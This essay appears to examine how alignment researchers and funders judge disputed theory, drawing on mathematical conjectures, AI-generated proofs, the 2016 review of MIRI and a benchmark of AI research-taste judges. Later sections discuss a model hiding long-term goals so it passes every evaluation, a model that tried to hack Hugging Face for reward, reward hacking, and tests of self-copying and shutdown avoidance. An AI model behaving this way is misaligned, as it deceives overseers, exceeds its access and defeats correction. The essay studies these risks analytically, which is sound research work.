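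That year Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture. M(n)/√n behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, whose frequencies come from the zeros of a function that Bernhard Riemann studied. The waves mostly cancel, but Odlyzko and te Riele showed that enough peaks sometimes nearly line up to push the sum above 1.06. Nobody has found an n for which the conjecture fails. It holds for every n up to at least 10¹⁶, and the first exception could have nearly 7 × 10³⁹ digits.

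Specialists were not very surprised. In 1942 Albert Ingham had shown that the conjecture could be true only if the frequencies of the waves satisfied exact relations that nobody had any reason to expect. This gave specialists grounds to doubt Mertens even though the numerical evidence supported him. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, he was nearly right, because the total then stays below n^0.51 once n is large enough.

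Specialists had less warning about the bunkbed conjecture. It concerns a network of points and lines with an identical copy above it, like the top half of a bunk bed. Vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. Each line in either bunk independently has a 50% chance of being erased, but all the posts remain. Pieter Kasteleyn conjectured in 1985 that, for any two points u and v in the lower bunk, u is at least as likely to remain connected to v as to the copy of v above it.

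This seems obvious, since a path to the copy has to climb a post. In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) call the conjecture "both natural and intuitively obvious". Mathematicians had proved it for several kinds of network, including all those with one or two posts, and had proved similar statements about random walks and a model of magnetism.

In 2024 Lawrence Hollom found a counterexample to a variant of the conjecture in which each link joins three points at once and survives in exactly one of the bunks. His example has six links in each bunk, and the chance of reaching the upper point is 13/64, compared with 12/64 for the lower one. This did not refute the original conjecture, because ordinary lines can't reproduce a three-way link exactly. Gladkov and colleagues first proved that the example still works if the links behave slightly differently, then built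 close enough approximations of the links from ordinary lines. Their counterexample to the original conjecture has 7,222 points and 14,442 lines in each bunk, and three posts.

Their first step would have interested Bruno, who complained that Asha's theorem failed if even one condition was slightly violated. Hollom's result became useful for ordinary networks once someone showed how much imprecision it could tolerate.

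### Wrong proofs of true theorems

Anyone can choose examples to make mathematical intuition look good or bad. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gathered many of them in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and noticed that published proofs often turn out to be flawed but their conclusions are usually true. Richard Hamming recalled that Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, thought most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers before they were published. According to Gian-Carlo Rota, she repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems.

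If Branwen is right, mathematicians often have better reasons for believing a theorem than the ones they write down. But the survey also includes cases where the conclusion was false. Topologists had found manifolds with an unusual property, Kervaire invariant one, in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and many expected the pattern to continue. They built conjectures on it and called the alternative the "Doomsday Hypothesis". Victor Snaith published a book on the subject, warning in the preface that it might be about "things which do not exist". Soon afterwards, in 2009, Michael Hopkins, Michael Hill and Douglas Ravenel proved that no such manifolds exist in dimension 254 or above.

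Experts can also go on believing a false theorem after someone has questioned it. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published an important result in 1990, and Carlos Simpson suggested in 1998 that it contained a mistake. According to the Nautilus article *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky remained convinced that the result was right until 2013, when he confirmed that the main theorem was false. He and Kapranov had proved the difficult cases but had not checked the simple one.

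Branwen calls the evidence anecdotal, and it is unlikely to be a random sample. Mathematicians try hardest to repair the theorems they need, and they may quietly stop citing the ones they can't repair. Suppose that of 100 flawed proofs, 60 have true conclusions and 40 have false ones. If mathematicians publish repairs for 50 of the true results but refutations of only 10 of the false ones, a later historian will find that 83% of the known cases had true conclusions, when the real figure is 60%. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a counterexample can expose a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one.

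Mathematicians may also do well because they mostly choose problems on which their intuition works. Branwen quotes Anders Sandberg, who suspects that mathematicians' intuition for what is true is limited to their own fields. This fits what psychologists have found about the conditions for expert intuition.

Their estimates of how long a problem will take look worse. Carl Ludwig Siegel remembered Hilbert telling an audience around 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people in the room might see Fermat's Last Theorem proved. Hilbert added that nobody there would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved the statement about 2^√2 within fifteen years, Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 and the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Hilbert was right that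 all three were true, but he had the order backwards, so he would have been a poor judge of tractability in a dispute over priorities.

### Checking every step

A computer-checked proof gives a fairer sample of errors, because its writers must go through everything the theorem depends on, including parts nobody suspected. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

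Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest such project. Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are those that cannot be broken down further. The proof of the classification, which shows that mathematicians' list of finite simple groups is complete, ran to about 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean and proved the whole classification.

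Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a flaw in a published argument for one of the key steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and used another route. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong. This is what Branwen would expect. But the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein notes in his list of errors in published proofs that Axiom also found counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification.

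False statements were therefore fairly common in the details, but the main result survived. One likely reason is that mathematicians had used the main result for decades and would probably have found contradictions if it were false, whereas hardly anyone used the minor claims. If so, a theorist's intuition is most reliable for statements that many people have already built on. Few statements in alignment theory have been used that much.

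### The exponent that was not 2

The obvious method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on this came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

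The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the two proofs that established this. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs or extended the result, and Shpilka (2026) explained OpenAI's proof for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no lower exponent is possible. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows takes about a billion operations, whereas an exponent of 2 would have meant 100 million.

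The second proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists. It uses that algorithm to compress a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, then compresses the result repeatedly. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

Researchers had spent decades finding faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, but that experience gave them little basis for judging how fast it could get. The best lower bounds were only multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which are consistent with an exponent of 2.

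The result also shows that after Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check whether the definitions capture what they meant, because the kernel can't check this. The formal version covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen proved in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, division makes no difference to the exponent, so the change matters little. But a reader has to know this to see that the formal theorem answers the original question.

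### Exotic spheres

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, on which topologists had been divided. Topologists count two spaces as the same if each point of one can be matched with a point of the other continuously in both directions. To be smoothly the same, the spaces need a matching that is also smooth in both directions. The function y = x³ matches the number line with itself and is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical slope at zero, so this matching does not qualify. The line is still smoothly the same as itself, because one can match every number with itself. An exotic sphere is continuously the same as the ordinary sphere, but no matching between them is smooth in both directions.

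The six papers describe families of exotic four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

That proof counts objects called monopoles. A second argument uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was excited to see this programme succeed but joked that, without a Lean proof, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison then set up a project to write one and invited readers to let their AI systems help. There is some reason for the caution, as Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

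### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or flattens space locally. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed that every polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant can be reversed.

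Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) tells how Levent Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample in July 2026. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's AI models. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

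Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends at least three different points to (0, 2, 0):

| Starting point | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (0, 2, −16) | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |

This map has no inverse, because it sends all three points to (0, 2, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional version is still open. Branwen's survey describes it as notorious for attracting false proofs, and nobody yet knows whether the statement they tried to prove is true.

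### Proof without understanding

Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that the counterexample shows the "how" without the "why". Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, said that if Moses brought down a tablet saying cancer can be cured, people would want to learn something from the answer as well as know it. Blumberg pointed out that Stephen Smale had put the Jacobian conjecture on his 1998 list of important problems because he expected a solution to teach mathematicians more about how things are structured.

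*Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. This claim is too strong if it means that nobody learned anything about the exponent of matrix multiplication, but it is more convincing when there are many more proofs than people can absorb. In October 2026, a headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column about mathematics and AI, announced a "deluge" of 377 proofs from OpenAI.

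STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they must submit publicly under their own names and include a video of one of them explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

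The video tests understanding, which a proof checker cannot do. The limit of five makes authors decide which of their results matter most, which they seldom had to do when a good theorem took a year to prove. Theorists who can have dozens of conjectures settled in a month still have to make that decision, because proving more theorems doesn't determine which ones matter.

### Faster answers in alignment theory

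AI provers will probably shorten some disputes in alignment theory. For example, they could look for the verifier that ARC's conjecture requires, or for versions of Asha's theorem that tolerate small violations. With their help, a theorist could also test several definitions of an agent in a week and discard those with absurd consequences.

Formal proof would have helped in the dispute over money pumps. Anyone trying to prove in Lean that capable agents must maximise expected utility would have had to state completeness, the condition Elliott Thornley later drew attention to. But Lean would not have stopped Alexander Turner from treating the reward function as a trained agent's goal, because his proofs were correct.

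Faster proof does not necessarily make theory a higher priority either. Bruno's rough estimate for truth, applicability, necessity and tractability was 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.048. If AI provers double tractability to 0.6, the product doubles to 0.096. But AI can also speed up Bruno's own experiments. If this makes it more likely that other research will do the job, and necessity falls to 0.25, the product is

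0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.048,

which is where he started. A theorist who argues that AI has made theory more urgent therefore needs to show that it will help theory more than it helps the alternatives.

### A forecast from 2016

Events can settle some questions that proofs can't, including what kind of AI people will build. In 2016, before researchers invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), Christiano wrote that a large neural network could plausibly reproduce the fast part of human thinking. He thought that adding simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and training the whole system with a form of reinforcement learning, might produce human-level AI. He argued that people should work on alignment for systems like these. He now thinks this account describes 2026 well, but that he put too much emphasis on inventing new methods and too little on scientific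 understanding.

He is judging his own forecast, and a claim that something is "plausible" is hard to prove wrong. But he published the forecast in advance and used it to recommend a research programme, so it deserves more credit than an explanation made after the fact.

HRAD's advocates did not base their programme on a rival forecast of this kind. However, the most ambitious case for HRAD, precise specification, depended on developers building an agent from a theory they understood. Frontier AI companies train large networks instead.

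This should lower Daniel Dewey's 25% for HRAD's applicability, much of which depended on the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the machine learning of 2017. To take invented figures that fit his total, suppose he gave that possibility 40%, with a 47.5% chance that HRAD would apply if it came true and a 10% chance otherwise:

0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.25.

Someone who became certain that advanced AI will resemble today's would lower their estimate to 10%. Christiano comes close to that view, since he expects AI to change no more on the way to broadly superhuman systems than it has in the past ten years. Anyone who thinks a new design may still replace neural networks would lower their estimate less. The case for deconfusion is also less affected, because people can be as confused about what a neural network is doing as they can about any other machine.

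Later events have supported MIRI's warnings more than its hopes for a design. Soares and Fallenstein worried about machines that reach their objectives in ways nobody intended, like the search algorithm that built a radio. Christiano says that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and cites a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. He was right about what AI would look like, but nobody yet knows whether prosaic methods can align it once it is much more capable.

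People can also disagree about what an event shows when they haven't agreed beforehand on what would count as failure. When Christiano gave his 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down, one reader objected that they had already failed. The reader thought that models from different developers had misbehaved at roughly similar rates in a recent wave of security incidents, although the developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. By that standard the methods still work.

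### Predictions that are too dangerous to test

Some predictions in alignment theory concern only systems that could overpower the people testing them. One is that an AI with ambitious long-term goals will behave well until it can safely stop behaving well. Christiano points out that a system that wanted people to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation.

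A test is informative only if a dangerous system is less likely to pass it than a safe one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such hidden goals, and a safe model passes an evaluation 99% of the time. A pass lowers that chance to about 4% if a dangerous model would pass only 40% of the time, but only to 9.9% if it hides its goals well enough to pass 98% of the time. The evaluation therefore becomes less useful as models become more capable. To get a clear answer, testers might have to give the model a real opportunity to take over, and they could not repeat the experiment if the model succeeded.

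Mertens's conjecture passed billions of checks and failed only at numbers too large for anyone to check. Before it was disproved, Ingham had found a reason to doubt it by studying the waves that add up to the total it bounds. Alignment theorists would like to understand networks in a similar way, so that they could predict how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to create. This is a good argument for theory and much of ARC's case for mechanistic estimates.

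Theorists who make claims about systems that nobody can test should still make predictions about systems that people can test. If Asha thinks capable models will hide their goals, she can predict that hiding will begin when models learn to tell an evaluation from real use, and increase as they get better at it. Bruno can plant a known goal in a series of increasingly capable models and measure how often each one reveals it. If models that easily recognise evaluations are just as open as models that can't, Asha should become less confident in her claim about the systems that nobody can test. If hiding increases as she predicted, Bruno has reason to take her claim more seriously, though he could still say that a trend among weak models may not continue.

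## Reviewers, structured debate and AI judges

Bruno's experiments with planted goals might take years, and Asha needs a salary in the meantime. Funders usually have to judge a research programme before anyone can prove or test its main claims. They can ask outside experts, defer to people they trust, or have the two sides debate. They can now ask an AI model too, though so far the models have not been good at judging research programmes.

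### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, because the work did not always fit an academic field and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and organised a review. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

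Seven computer science professors and one graduate student assessed whether the work was new, difficult and well argued. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic) also considered whether it would make AI safer. Logical induction got no external review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it.

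Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

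Reviews of the paper on self-reference show why it helped to judge the mathematics separately from its applicability. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer estimates that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and calls the results an important milestone. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

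Even after the reviews, Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any grant to MIRI from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the largest it had considered. It chose $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment and partly to recognize MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem.

### Predicting the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews before they came in. Soares (2016) published his predictions and his replies to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He gave the paper on self-reference a 10% chance of a "good" external review. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called another paper's result incorrect. An external reviewer then found several problems in that paper's main proof but suspected that it could be fixed, and MIRI published clarifications. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI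 (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and said that the reviews mostly matched its low-confidence predictions.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations, *whether or not* it had made real progress. If that is right, an unfavourable review is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who starts at 50% should then drop only to

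0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47.

A favourable review would be twice as likely if MIRI had made progress (20% against 10%), so it would raise the probability of progress from 50% to 67%. This helps explain why one outstanding machine-learning researcher's enthusiasm for logical induction had so much influence on the much larger grant of 2017. But anyone who keeps asking reviewers will eventually find one who likes the work. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 10% chance of liking a worthless paper, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

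Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) that it would not generally offer a lab a comparable grant on the strength of one review alone, and that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. The review had made it more confident that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which is a much weaker claim than saying the research would probably work.

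Soares thought MIRI's choice of problems depended on mathematical intuition, and that this was one reason its conversations with Open Philanthropy had to be so detailed. "Transferring the reasoning behind inchoate mathematical intuitions turns out to be really difficult," he wrote. He hoped people could judge these intuitions more objectively as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

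He could still explain much of the disagreement. He agreed with an adviser that people probably wouldn't have a strong theoretical understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The first difference is about whether theoretical understanding is necessary, and the second is partly about whether the research is applicable. A reviewer can't settle either question by checking a paper's proofs.

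### What a lack of interest means

Dewey returned to the reviews in his 2017 assessment and thought that AI researchers' lack of interest in HRAD should count against it. If HRAD were good basic science, he would expect a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognise it, even if its style was unfamiliar. The reviewers had described MIRI's questions and conclusions accurately, so they seemed to have understood the papers they were judging. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, so their lack of interest in HRAD was presumably not just dislike of MIRI.

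Dewey also gave the best argument he knew on the other side. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had become advocates of it. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication, which could also explain the lack of support for HRAD. But he could point to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory work, and to no equivalent for HRAD. The technical advisers he trusted most had looked at HRAD closely and were unconvinced.

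This is a sensible way to treat unpopularity, but the reviewers' opinions may not have been fully independent. If most of them had learned what good research looks like from the same successes in machine learning, eight sceptical reviews should count for less than eight independent pieces of evidence.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers discuss a simpler version of this problem, in which two people who are equally well informed and reason equally well reach different conclusions. In David Christensen's example, two friends with the same record at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks that each should become much less confident in their answer, and that neither can dismiss the other's just because their own calculation came out differently, since that calculation is what they disagree about.

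Adam Elga turned this into a rule, which philosophers call the equal weight view. When two people disagree, each should be as confident of being right as they would have been before considering the question, if they had known that they would disagree. Someone who would have put their chance of being right at 50% should still put it at 50% after learning of the disagreement.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence. If Asha has judged the evidence correctly and Bruno has misjudged it, she has good reason to change her view less than he does, however similar their qualifications. But each of them thinks they are the one who judged it correctly. Kelly can reply that good evidence is still good even if someone misreads it.

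A tacit intuition makes this harder because the evidence isn't shared. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen disagreed with David Lewis about free will, although he admired Lewis and thought Lewis had understood all his arguments. His best guess was that he had some insight he couldn't communicate. But Lewis could have said the same of himself, and so can Asha and Bruno each.

On Christensen's principle, the fact that Bruno lacks Asha's intuition isn't enough reason for him to reject it or for her to ignore his doubts. Elga's rule requires each of them to estimate how often people like Asha are right about such things. They could check her record on lemmas, but she has none on future AI systems. Kelly's view lets Asha keep her opinion if her intuition is responding to something real, as the neonatal nurses' intuitions were, but she would probably feel just as sure if it weren't.

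Elga also noticed that people in complicated disputes rarely regard each other as equals. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so each already thinks the other has poor judgement in that area. MIRI and its critics have the same problem, because they disagree about how hard alignment is, which research is promising and who is qualified to judge it. That may excuse them from moving toward each other's views, but it also makes it easy for them to ignore each other's arguments.

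Dewey did something in between. He kept his own view but would not put the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth as low as 1%, and he wrote that its researchers' optimism raised the lowest probability he was willing to give HRAD. Even a little deference can matter a lot here. Suppose MIRI's researchers thought HRAD had an 80% chance of being very helpful. If Dewey gave them a 10% chance of having the right estimate, he would have to put HRAD's chances at 8% or more, however hopeless it looked to him. If he gave them 1%, that minimum would be 0.8%. (Apart from the 1%, these figures are invented.)

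### Looking for a crux

People can also try to find out why they disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, popularised a method called double crux, in which two people look for a claim on which both their views depend and investigate that instead of the original question. For Asha and Bruno, the claim could be that trained networks come close enough to her theorem's four conditions for a tolerant version of it to apply. She would have to be willing to give up the theorem if the claim were false, and he would have to be willing to help her extend it if the claim were true. They could then test the claim by measuring some networks.

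This is often harder because people can have several independent reasons for a view. In Issa Rice's formula for the case for HRAD, a supporter who gives up on precise theories can still appeal to the value of imprecise ones. Only the claim about rival research would change that supporter's mind by itself.

Christiano looked for cruxes with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in a written discussion on 11 December 2022. They seemed at first to disagree about how much of total investment would go to alignment. Christiano expected 5–50%, and Alfour expected 1–5%. But Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count much of the spending as real alignment work. Alfour agreed, so they stopped debating the percentages.

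They then discussed whether alignment researchers can get useful feedback. Alfour thought that people are bad at getting it when they work on abstract ideas. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, before it became dangerous. If deceptive models turned out to be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study them in advance too.

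Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Alfour asked how an AI supervisor could keep up with an AI planner that learned new techniques, and Christiano explained that in his scheme both would receive the same data. They then found a more basic difference. Alfour worried that even well-aligned models would be combined with tools, notes and other models into larger systems that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that methods such as adversarial training and interpretability would not help with this, but he wasn't convinced that it was the main difficulty. He asked how it differed from people handing over more of their thinking to computers. Alfour answered that it didn't, except that machine learning would take it to an extreme.

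They began by disagreeing about whether researchers could align a model and ended by disagreeing about what happens to aligned models afterwards. Finding the second disagreement was useful, but neither of them could check who was right.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The worried group were experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

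Hardly anyone changed their mind during the project. The worried group's median forecast fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, including harms short of extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. So they disagreed more about how soon AI could do great harm, and in what form, than about whether it could.

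These people had agreed to take part and were trying to understand each other. If they couldn't get closer to agreement, a few more meetings probably wouldn't have brought Dewey and MIRI much closer either.

### AI researchers and AI judges

Baig, Joren and Benton note in *TASTE* (2026) that most efforts to automate research concentrate on fields where results are easy to score, such as mathematics and software engineering. For example, RE-Bench tests AI agents on research engineering, and PaperBench tests them on replicating published papers. Tests of this kind often use automatic scores or detailed marking schemes. When scoring is automatic, an agent can try something, check its score and try again.

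Nobody can score a research proposal this way before doing the research. Baig and colleagues therefore tested whether models could choose between proposals as experienced safety researchers would. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had strongly preferred one proposal.

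The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose it 77% of the time. The worst model scored about 41%, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few pairs.

Even the 60% might be partly luck. A person tossing a coin would get at least 55 of the 92 right about 4% of the time, and if 19 people did this, one for each model in the comparison, the chance that at least one of them would do that well is roughly even. However, Fable 5 also rose from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to score each proposal separately, so the result is probably not all luck.

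Models had particular trouble when the two proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Raters were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, and the models saw the same instructions. The models focused on this anyway, and when Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

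Skill at other work did not seem to help models judge proposals. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A funder who asked one of them to settle a dispute between Asha and Bruno would learn very little.

### What the experts' labels measure

The researchers didn't agree with each other much either. Before any discussion, their preferences matched those of other raters 53% of the time, little better than chance. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two raters in the other discussion pair.

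| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase the researchers' overall agreement with people outside the conversation. Only those who were still strongly confident afterwards agreed with outsiders clearly more often than chance, and they accounted for fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. When Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, agreement rose further.

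They also studied recordings of the discussions to find out why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A short conversation can fix both problems. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. These last two kinds of disagreement are much more like the ones in alignment theory.

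The test includes only confident preferences with a clear gap, which is a reasonable way to get reliable labels but leaves out most of the hard cases. A model that scored 100% would only have shown that it could predict one researcher's view of pairs on which researchers mostly agree. The proposals were also for short experimental projects, so the test doesn't directly measure whether a model could judge work on agent foundations.

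Raters can also agree without being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two raters make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 77% agreement would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. But if they picked up the same fashions from the same colleagues, they could agree 77% of the time and be no better than chance at finding the better proposal.

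The schedule also gave them only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Dewey spent far longer than ten minutes on a single programme and was still unsure.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. This method doesn't need experts to label pairs, and it has the advantage of testing predictions against what actually happened, but it rewards models for predicting what will be popular. A model that proposed HRAD in a year when almost nobody worked on it would have scored badly, whether or not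 HRAD was a good idea.

*IdeaTaste* partly answers this. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models had not found good ideas that people had missed. But this evidence again relies on expert opinion.

### Deciding without agreement

A funder can decide how to spend its money while researchers still disagree. In an invented example, a funder has $10 million for Asha's theory, Bruno's measurements or both. Everyone thinks the full sum would give Bruno's programme a 30% chance of preventing a certain kind of disaster. Asha's camp thinks the same money would give her programme a 50% chance, and Bruno's camp thinks 10%. If the funder trusts both camps equally, it will take the average, 30%, and have no reason to prefer one programme over the other.

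Splitting the money works well if a programme can do most of its good with half the budget. Say that half the money buys 80% of the chance that the full sum would. Asha's camp then gives her programme 40% and Bruno's 24%. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.54,

which is better than the 50% for theory alone. Bruno's camp gives her programme 8%, so its figure is 1 − 0.92 × 0.76, or just over 30%, about the same as for measurements alone. Both camps can accept the split without changing their minds about anything. But if half the money bought only half the chance, the figures would fall to 36% and 19%, and each camp would want the funder to back its favourite.

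In that case a cheap test may be better. Suppose that for $1 million Asha can try her theory on a small problem. She will succeed 80% of the time if the full programme would work and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. The two camps' estimates for her programme would change like this:

| | Before the test | If she succeeds | If she fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha's camp | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Bruno's camp | 10% | 31% | 3% |

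Both camps will think her programme is at least slightly better than the 30% alternative if she succeeds, and worse if she fails. They will therefore agree about what to fund, although a success will move their estimates further apart.

Neither camp would want to pay for this test, because each is already fairly sure what the funder should do. If each programme's chance of success is proportional to its funding, spending $1 million on the test reduces that chance by a tenth. With the test, Asha's camp expects a 49.5% chance of success instead of 50%, and Bruno's expects 27% instead of 30%. The undecided funder expects 38% instead of 30%, so it should be careful about letting the two camps decide whether a test is worth running.

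More argument would help only if it could move Bruno's camp from 10% to above 30%, or Asha's from 50% to below 30%. The worried forecasters moved by five points. A short discussion is still worth having first, because somebody may have misread the proposal.

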